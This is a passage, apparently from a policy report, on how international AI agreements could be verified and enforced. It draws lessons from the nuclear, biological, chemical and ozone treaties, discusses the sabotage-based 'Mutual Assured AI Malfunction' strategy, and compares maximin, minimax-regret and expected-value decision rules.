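In Gan's simulations, much depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If it can, a one-sided 12-month pause with continued safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%, so the rival's agreement adds very little. But two domestic safety rules that slow the leader late in development raise the chance of catastrophe to 87% and 97%, because they let the reckless follower catch up when AI is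 most dangerous.

One-sided openness may help when states race mainly out of fear. If the payoff for racing alone in the original game were 2 instead of 4, a state would restrain itself if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same, and otherwise race. A country that opened its own laboratories first could raise its rival's estimate that it would show restraint, even without getting any access in return. An open society would give up the least by doing this, since inspectors would learn less that was not already public.

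In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related kind of reassurance, in which the United States tries to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. One method is to make public promises that it would be penalized for breaking, but they identify two difficulties. A penalty that matters today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful, and a sincere government might change its mind or lose office.

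They think partial reassurance could still prevent a war, because rivals are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will get it, and whether the country would want to use it that way. A country that opened its laboratories would have to be careful about what it showed, though. Evidence that it was keeping to a limit could calm a rival, but a demonstration of its newest model could convince the rival that it was behind and needed to hurry.

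## How have earlier treaties dealt with cheating and non-members?

Governments have had to deal with secretive members and non-members in treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Inspection powers under these treaties ranged from none to a right to search any site in a member state.

### Nuclear weapons and undeclared sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept inspections. Some governments feared industrial espionage, so the standard inspection agreement limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points" at declared sites. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's foreign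 ministry (DFAT), explains that negotiators accepted this limit because they assumed that most states could not afford a separate secret programme and that inspectors would easily notice one.

Iraq belonged to the NPT while running a secret nuclear programme, which came to light only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The first sign that Iraq had enriched uranium came from microscopic particles on the clothes of hostages it had held. Major parts of the programme were far from any declared site, and other work took place at declared sites in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits.

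The IAEA had a right to conduct "special inspections" elsewhere, but seldom used it. According to DFAT, the longer the right went unused, the more governments treated it as suitable only for very exceptional circumstances. By about 2008, the agency had tried to use it to investigate a suspected secret activity only once, in North Korea.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can sign. It lets inspectors go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, at two hours' notice or less if they are already inspecting there. They can visit other places on 24 hours' notice to settle a question, and can take samples to look for nuclear traces. Negotiators thought a state could not remove the evidence within 24 hours. An AI operator can stop a training run and delete the files in minutes, so an AI agency could not rely on short-notice inspections and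 would need records that the operator cannot alter.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 132 non-nuclear NPT members that had ratified it by September 2021, but Iran had stopped applying it that February. Syria and North Korea had not signed it when DFAT's paper appeared. The states that most need extra monitoring will tend to decline it if they can, so an AI agreement should include access to undeclared sites from the start.

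North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors under its safeguards agreement in 1992, but their findings did not match its declaration. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access to two more sites, and when North Korea refused, the board reported it to the Security Council. After a decade of failed deals, North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had noticed the problem in time, but the treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice, and nobody could make North Korea stay or disarm.

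India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. (Israel neither confirms nor denies having them.) After India's first test in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. Countries can therefore lift a penalty for staying out of a treaty once the non-member becomes a valuable partner.

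### Biological weapons without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain drafted a treaty to ban them everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped Britain's provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research when they negotiated the final text. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

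Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) puts Biopreparat's staff at 50,000 or more across 52 sites, with perhaps another 15,000 people at defence ministry facilities. Some sites were workshops or cover operations, but civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15% of the work at any of them.

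Staff might not expose a secret AI project. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed about fifty times as many people as Google DeepMind credited on its first Gemini models, yet it stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years. One clue came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the treaty, and Davis recalls a senior British official dismissing the threat as "nebulous" in 1979. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

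American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. The treaty allowed them to complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to open its military biological facilities, but the talks on access had collapsed by 1996. In 2014 three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

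The lack of inspections also made it hard for an honest state to prove that it had stopped. Davis thinks Soviet leaders never believed that the United States had given up its weapons. American agencies had added to this distrust by using a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that a secret US programme continued. They ended the deception in 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that it did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat, so better monitoring of the United States might not have changed that decision either. But monitoring would have removed one excuse for it. Without inspections, two AI rivals would also find it hard to prove that they had halted a project.

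Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Belfield, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. In November 2026 the treaty had 189 members but still no inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

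### Chemical weapons and a right nobody used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, has much stronger checks. Members declare their chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and destroy them while its inspectors watch. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Inspectors also routinely visit commercial plants that handle chemicals of concern.

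The treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand one at any location in another member state, and the host may shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser would have had to reveal some of what it knew and might have faced a retaliatory demand. An inspection that found nothing would also have helped to clear the suspect. The OPCW could thoroughly confirm that declared weapons had been destroyed, but the search for undeclared ones depended on governments that did not want to make an accusation. An AI agency could avoid this problem by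 choosing some of its short-notice visits at random from a list of plausible sites. Those visits would not imply an accusation, and they would keep inspectors in practice.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, within weeks of an August sarin attack near Damascus that killed hundreds of people and led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which an international operation removed by June 2014. But the declaration was incomplete, and Syria amended it repeatedly as inspectors found gaps. Its forces used sarin again in April 2017. In 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that more than 100 additional sites might have been involved in the programme.

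Russia used its veto to protect its ally Syria. In February 2017 it and China blocked sanctions, and that November it ended the mandate of the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying who carried out chemical attacks. The OPCW's members responded in June 2018 by voting, 82 to 24, to let the organisation assign blame itself. A treaty body can therefore keep investigating after a veto, though it cannot impose UN sanctions.

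### The ozone treaty and the price of staying out

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries outside the treaty, so they required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later, members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and refuse non-members' products that contained them. A non-member that could show it was meeting the same limits could be exempted.

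The Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out because they did not want to pay for substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 2009 every UN member state belonged.

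The trade ban and the fund reinforced each other. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 3 units, and that staying out of the treaty costs it 1 unit of lost trade for each member. With two members, an outsider saves 3 units and loses 2, so it stays out. With five, it would lose 5, so it joins, and staying out then costs the remaining outsiders more. If a fund pays 2 of the 3 units, two members are enough to start this process. In reality, large markets matter much more than small ones, and members must be willing to bear trade losses of their own.

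The treaty also benefited from a kind of monitoring that AI lacks. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended worldwide, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, without anyone entering the country. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The foam makers using CFC-11 had little strategic value to the Chinese government, so it sacrificed little by correcting the violation. A secret AI project would have no such distinctive emissions, and its government might consider it vital.

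### Which tools would carry over to AI?

The table compares how much force each tool would have against an ordinary state and against one of the two leading AI powers.

| Tool | Who controls it | Against most states | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips and markets | Chip-making countries and large importers | Strong | Weak against the United States; mainly an offer to China |
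| Shared benefits | Owners of chips and models, and donor governments | Strong where computing power is scarce | Limited, except for lighter export controls on China |
| Sanctions | The Security Council, or states acting together | Costly, but some governments endure them | A veto blocks UN sanctions; others would pay heavily to act alone |
| Referral to the Security Council | The treaty's governing body | Useful if no permanent member objects | Mostly publicity |
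| Threat of sabotage | States with strong cyber or military forces | Feasible | Feasible, with a risk of war between nuclear powers |

Article III of the NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. Belfield would apply the same principle to advanced chips in a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members could export them in quantity only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant. Governments would have fewer suppliers to coordinate than in the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods that Belfield considers has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A registry of chips could start with reports from six companies.

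The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of this supply. A government such as Saudi Arabia's, which wants large data centres but cannot make the chips, would have to take their conditions seriously. But an export ban would leave a violator with the chips it already has. Belfield discusses one kind of built-in lock that would slow or disable a chip unless an outside party regularly renewed its permission to run. This lock would give the suppliers power over existing data centres, so many buyers would object to it.

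China has already lost much of its legal access to advanced chips, so a threat to withhold them has less force. Suppliers could still offer to relax export controls in return for verification, which Belfield considers an advantage of his plan over the present rules. That offer is worth less if China can get the chips anyway. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, but Epoch AI's more recent estimate is much higher.

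The tool is weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle stop supplying chips and machines, but both depend on American military protection. The ban on AI products in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would have the same weakness, and customs officers could hardly enforce it. The ozone treaty's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided it was not feasible. Access to cloud services and AI models would be easier to restrict.

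### What could leading states offer?

The nearest AI equivalent of the ozone fund would be offering computing power or access to finished models to countries that accept monitoring. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan deliberately recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds a recurring objection to such plans, which is that a club of advanced states may deepen the division between countries that have the technology and countries that don't.

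The ozone fund partly avoided this because donors and recipients had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. An AI fund could copy that rule. It would also need to offer something recipients could not easily buy, such as reliable computing time at a low price, and keep the power to withdraw it. A donor that made a one-time gift of chips would have very little influence afterwards.

Money can bring even a permanent member back into compliance when it has broken a treaty because of poverty. In 1995 Russia said it could not end CFC production by the deadline. Other governments helped pay to close the factories, the treaty's members put conditions on Russian exports, and production ended in 2000. Neither the United States nor China would break an AI agreement for lack of money. Each would want different benefits, above all confidence that the other was also holding back. Boudreaux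 and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that the leading AI states have reached a similar understanding.

### Referral and sanctions

Iran's case shows how much the effect of a referral depends on relations between the permanent members. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions. In September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes any Council action as unlikely.

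The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a permanent member of the Security Council could not use its veto to shield a violator from renewed sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and the sanctions would then return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. By 28 September, six old resolutions were back in force, according to a British statement in a United Nations transcript.

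Russia and China dispute that the snapback was legal. Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they tried to stop a Council discussion of the Iran sanctions committee and lost by 11 votes to 2. But *The National*'s *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee still had no chair that September and had been largely paralysed. The snapback formally bypassed the veto, but sanctions also need governments to inspect cargo, freeze accounts and report violations, and Russia and China, both large economies, would not help.

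The dispute has also damaged the NPT's other work. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome, mainly because members could not settle on a paragraph about Iran's non-compliance, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

An AI treaty could adopt a snapback for most of its members, but the United States and China would have to approve suspended penalties against themselves in advance. Neither has reason to do so while it rejects limits on its laboratories. They might accept a narrower automatic response. If the agency found that one of them had broken its limits, the other would be released from its own after 30 days. That would need no Council vote, and each country could carry it out alone. It would also restart the race the agreement was meant to stop, so the parties would want a way to dispute a finding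 during those 30 days.

Sanctions may fail even when the permanent members agree. The Council imposed them on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test and tightened them for more than a decade, but the country still built a nuclear arsenal. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Sanctions probably slowed the programme and made it more expensive. Delaying an AI violator would also be useful, and a delay of months may matter more in AI than a delay of years did in the nuclear case.

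### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state could also threaten to stop a dangerous project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat already exists. They expect states to disable any rival project that seems likely to bring lasting dominance or to escape human control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and model it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

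A state would carry out the threat in stages, first spying on AI developers, then secretly corrupting a training run or making its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply. Missiles would come next, followed by attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that better cyberattacks would make missiles unnecessary.

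Hendrycks and colleagues think defending a data centre against sabotage would be very difficult. Building a large one underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Unlike the other tools, sabotage doesn't require a vote, a treaty or the target's cooperation, so a permanent member of the Security Council couldn't veto it. They consider a moratorium without verification "toothless" and expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. The ozone treaty is a counterexample, since it succeeded without such a threat, but it restricted a commercial chemical for which substitutes were being developed. Their claim is more plausible for a capability that armed forces badly want.

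MAIM still faces the monitoring problem, because a state cannot sabotage a project it hasn't found, and a small hidden site would escape saboteurs as easily as inspectors. States must also judge when a project has become intolerable, and a mistaken attack might start a war, whereas a mistaken inspection wastes only a few days. If the sabotage is secret, a developer may blame a failed training run on faulty software and so have no reason to be deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear to each other how they would escalate and that they are ready to act, which would be easier with the regular talks that an agreement provides.

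They also suggest that the threat of attack could give states leverage to demand inspections. Events in Iran suggest the opposite. In June 2025, inspectors were due to visit a newly disclosed enrichment site at Isfahan on the day Israel began air strikes, which the United States later joined. The inspectors cancelled the visit and, as of November 2026, did not know the site's exact location. Iran has since kept them out of every bombed facility. It says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026).

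The strikes destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme, but they also left inspectors unable to account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not done so for well over a year. An attack on an AI project could also leave inspectors unable to account for what survived. It might even fail to destroy the most important asset, the model, because a developer can keep copies in several places.

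Syria in 2013 is better evidence that a threat of attack can help monitoring. The United States threatened air strikes and held back when Syria agreed to join the chemical weapons treaty, which gave inspectors access to Syria's declared weapons and production sites for the first time. Syria still cheated, but it gave up a large part of its stock. The cases of Iran and Syria suggest that a threat helps monitoring most when the target has a clear way to avoid the attack and believes that cooperation will prevent it. Unlike Iran and Syria, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre in either country would carry dangers that the strikes on Iran did not.

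### Would states have behaved the same without the treaties?

The treaties may deserve less credit than these records suggest. As Downs and colleagues warned, states tend to sign treaties that require what they already plan to do, and there are examples from each of the three weapons treaties. The United States ended its biological weapons programme before anyone signed the ban. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the chemical treaty opened for signature. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991.

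A treaty's compliance rate can be a misleading measure of its effect. Suppose that 90 of 100 states would never build a certain weapon and the other 10 would build it without a treaty. Six of those 10 stay out of the treaty and build the weapon. The other four join, and inspections deter two of them while two cheat. The treaty then has 94 members, of which 92 (98%) comply, while all six non-members have the weapon. Comparing the two groups makes the treaty look extremely effective, although it changed the behavior of only two states.

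Undetected cheating can also make a treaty's record look better than it is. Before 1991 Iraq counted as a compliant member of the NPT, and for years the biological weapons treaty had no proven violator. Comparisons of inspection systems can also mislead. DFAT points out that the major nuclear violations after 1997 involved states without an Additional Protocol, but a government with something to hide has good reason not to sign one.

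The best evidence that treaties change behaviour comes from states that altered course when the terms changed. China and India refused to join the ozone treaty, then joined soon after its members agreed to help pay their costs. The timing is consistent with the money having mattered, though other factors, including the growing supply of substitutes, also played a part. Syria had kept chemical weapons for decades and gave up most of its declared stock within a year of joining the treaty that bans them. The threat of air strikes probably did more than the treaty to bring this about, but the treaty provided the inspectors and procedures that made it possible.

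An AI agreement would need the same kind of evidence, from a state that cut back a large existing training programme after signing. If a hundred governments that have never trained a frontier model signed, the compliance rate would be very high, but none of them would have had such a programme to cut back.

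## Why choose a policy by its worst outcome?

The history of treaties gives no reliable probability that the next one will succeed. Governments face a similar problem when they approve a medicine, build a dam or limit a pollutant. They know roughly what could happen but disagree about how likely it is. They can estimate the probabilities anyway and choose the policy with the best average result, or they can compare the policies by their worst outcomes.

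### Three rules that can disagree

Suppose a government must choose one of three crops to subsidise before it knows whether growing conditions over the next few years will be good or bad. Call the options Bold, Middle and Safe. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of the result if the government chooses option *a* and conditions are *s*. This value measures how much the result matters to the government, which may differ from what the result is worth in money.

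Expected value is the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability, *p*(*s*). The government chooses the option with the highest average:

expected value of *a* = sum over all *s* of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The government finds each option's lowest value and takes the option for which that value is highest:

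worst result of *a* = minimum over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*)

Minimax regret compares each result with what the government could have had. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result that any option would have given in the same conditions:

regret of *a* in *s* = (maximum over all options *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*)) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

The government finds each option's largest regret and takes the option for which it is smallest.

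| Option | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| Middle | 60 | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| Safe | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Safe is the maximin choice because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −20 for Middle and −80 for Bold. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy in the same conditions. In good conditions Bold is best, with 100, so Middle's regret is 40 and Safe's is 90. In bad conditions Safe is best, with 0, so Middle's regret is 20 and Bold's is 80. Middle is therefore the minimax regret choice, since its largest regret is 40, compared with 80 for Bold and 90 for Safe.

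Expected value depends on the probability of good conditions, *p*. It is 180*p* − 80 for Bold, 80*p* − 20 for Middle and 10*p* for Safe. Bold has the highest expected value if *p* is above 0.6, Middle if *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.6, and Safe if *p* is lower. A government that thought good conditions were 70% likely would choose a different policy under each rule.

Maximin requires the least information. The government only has to rank the results from worst to best, so raising Bold's best result from 100 to a million would make no difference. Minimax regret requires the sizes of the gaps between results and a complete list of options. Expected value requires sizes and probabilities, but lets the government compare two options without considering the rest. All three rules require a full list of the conditions that might occur, and leaving out a once-in-a-century drought could change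 any of the answers.

### The case for ignoring probabilities

An argument for maximin needs roughly four premises:

1. Nobody can justify particular probabilities for the conditions that might occur.
2. A public decision should not rest on numbers that nobody can justify.
3. One option has a worst result that people could live with, while the others could end in a result they could not.
4. Whatever else the riskier options might bring matters much less than avoiding that result.

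The premise about missing probabilities describes what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *We simply do not know* (Sunstein, 2024) defines it as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In an example the article takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the number.

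The statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory for decisions of this kind. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) includes the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample. If the inspector knew how often batches of each quality arrived, the best rule would be the one with the lowest average loss. Wald thought that such probabilities were usually unknown and in many problems might not exist. He considered it reasonable in those cases to choose the rule with the smallest maximum loss.

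Wald also compared the problem to a game in which Nature chooses the conditions and the inspector chooses the response. He conceded that Nature hardly wants to hurt anyone, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, because its choice is unknown. His argument cautiously defends preparing for the worst as reasonable, but doesn't show that every rational person would do so.

Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, the choice with the smallest maximum loss has the best average result for one particular set of probabilities, which he called the least favourable. In the crop example, this applies if the government is willing to choose by lottery. Giving Bold a 20% chance and Middle an 80% chance cuts the largest regret from 40 to 32, averaged over the lottery. The average is 32 in good conditions (0.8 × 40) and also in bad ones (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20). The least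 favourable probability of good conditions is 0.6, where expected value ranks Bold and Middle equally. A minister who ran this lottery without estimating any probabilities would therefore be acting as if good conditions had a 60% chance.

### Worst result or largest regret?

The first two premises rule out expected value, but they don't yet favour maximin, because minimax regret does without probabilities as well. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, argues that regret is the only defensible version of the worst-case idea in statistics. (Savage actually preferred the word "loss", since "regret" suggests an emotion and people often never learn what they missed.)

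His example is a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injuries if it is not. Under maximin, the owner should throw it away, which seems reasonable. But suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, and the test is wrong 5% of the time. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test has an average result of −1.45 (0.95 × −1 + 0.05 × −10), which is worse than the −1 from buying a new one. Under maximin, the owner should therefore throw the ladder away without relying on the test, and the same is true for any test that is less than perfect.

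Under minimax regret, the owner should use the test, which is the sensible answer. Discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1. Relying on the test limits the average regret to 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound.

Savage did not think that anyone could defend minimax regret for every decision. He imagined an even-money bet that the engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a bettor who may choose at random should toss a coin to decide how to bet. Almost anyone who knew about cars at the time would have bet against obsolescence, but the rule leaves out knowledge that people cannot turn into agreed probabilities.

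Savage found the minimax regret rule most convincing when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what other options put at risk. If someone prefers a different choice because of a broker's tip, the decision-maker can answer that the recommended option can fall short by only a little, whatever happens, and that the alternative has no such limit. Savage thought such cases were common because information is often cheap. A modest survey or trial may greatly reduce the largest regret in a decision that affects millions of people.

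The same idea can help people who share goals but disagree about the facts. Suppose one minister thinks good conditions are 90% likely and another thinks they are 20% likely. Middle is the choice that neither can call a serious mistake, because the first expects it to fall 30 units short of Bold and the second expects it to fall 6 units short of Safe. The second minister would expect Bold to fall 46 units short of Safe, and the first would expect Safe to fall 73 units short of Bold.

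Savage admitted that this group version is "flagrantly undemocratic", because nine optimists would have no more influence than one. Members might also lie about their beliefs to sway the result. But the group version can produce agreement where evidence cannot. In another of his examples, Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% opposed it. They must place one joint bet on which side won. If they agree to follow the majority in a sample of 1,001 ballots, each believes there is only about a 0.08% chance of losing. They can agree on this procedure beforehand, even though the sample will not change either one's mind and one of them will wish he could withdraw after seeing it.

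In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski applies this approach to public policy, building on Wald's theory to ask how governments should use economic models that only approximate reality. He argues for minimax regret because it keeps a policy as close as possible to the best available one across all the conditions that might hold. The largest regret therefore measures how much worse than the best policy the chosen one could turn out to be because the government didn't know which conditions held.

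Minimax regret, the rule of minimizing the largest possible loss compared with the best choice, can lead a government to split people between two policies. Suppose a health service has a treatment that saves 50 of every 100 patients, and a new treatment that will save somewhere between 30 and 80. Compared with the best choice, the service could lose up to 30 lives per hundred patients by keeping everyone on the old treatment, and up to 20 by moving everyone to the new one. If it gives the new treatment to 60% of patients, it can lose at most 12 per hundred. Under maximin, it would keep everyone on the old treatment. The split also produces evidence about which treatment works better, so the service can change the proportions later. Some people would object to treating identical patients differently, although a random draw would give each patient the same chance of getting the new treatment.

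### When is maximin reasonable?

John Rawls used maximin for a narrower purpose in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people agreeing on the basic rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Maximin would lead them to judge each set of rules by the life of the worst-off person, since any of them might turn out to be that person.

Rawls accepted that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions. He thought it made sense when three conditions hold together: the people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to results they could hardly accept, such as the loss of basic liberties.

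The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy. Officials often appeal to a precautionary principle, which says roughly that they should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it, but they disagree about what it requires. *A core precautionary principle* (Gardiner, 2006) proposes using maximin when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Without the realism requirement, a government could reject almost any policy by imagining a far-fetched disaster that might follow from it.

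Requiring threats to be realistic brings back some judgement about likelihood. An official who dismisses a threat as far-fetched has in effect given it a probability close to zero. But this is much easier than giving every threat a number. The official can rule out an invasion from space and still have no idea whether a new chemical's chance of causing widespread harm is 1% or 20%.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule or formula captures precaution. It describes various precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. A ship's crew may slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep extra distance from rocks, none of which requires comparing the worst results of complete plans. This limits what Gardiner's rule can explain about caution in general, but the rule can still be used when his conditions hold.

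The strictest objection to precaution is that it forbids everything. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a principle of avoiding risk rules out both. One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, a loose limit might cause over 100 deaths a year, but a strict one could also do harm, for example if higher water bills drove households to private wells with more arsenic. This is a strong objection to a vague demand for safety, but it doesn't apply to maximin, which compares the worst result of regulating with the worst result of doing nothing and picks the option whose worst result is less bad.

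Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, nevertheless calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. He makes exceptions for four situations:

- The worst case is very bad and reasonably likely.
- The worst case is highly unlikely but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost on average.
- Regulators cannot assign probabilities.
- The risks have "fat tails", meaning that extreme harm is more probable than moderately bad outcomes would suggest.

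In the first two situations, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can justify preventing the worst case, so maximin adds little except a simpler way to reach the same answer. Maximin matters more when the probabilities are unknown, but even then Sunstein warns against strict regulation if it would impose enormous costs or give up enormous gains. A new technology might offer a small or unknown chance of a medical breakthrough as well as of a disaster, but a maximin choice depends only on the disaster.

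### Can a tiny risk outweigh any gain?

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin led to absurd decisions, since anyone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. In Harsanyi (1975), *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job, however safe flying is and however good the other job is.

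Rawls's conditions are a good reply to this example. Airlines' safety records give a fair idea of the chance of a crash, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Two of the three conditions therefore fail, and Rawls would not recommend maximin here. But this reply limits maximin to special cases, and people need another way to decide whether they are facing one.

Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you are acting as if that result were at least 50% likely. By the same reasoning, he argued, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were certain or nearly so.

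The crop example shows that "nearly certain" is sometimes an exaggeration. Expected value favours Safe only if bad conditions are more than about 71% likely, so choosing Safe implies believing they are at least that likely. If Middle lost only 0.1 in bad conditions instead of 20, choosing Safe would imply believing they were at least 99.8% likely. Harsanyi's charge is therefore most serious when a policy gives up a large gain to avoid a small loss.

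Savage believed in personal probabilities but disputed the claim that people always have them. He argued that a person's judgements can be so vague that they do not know their own mind well enough to act on a precise number. Someone forced to pick one of the two election bets might choose almost at random, and it would be odd to base a national policy on that choice as if it were a firm belief.

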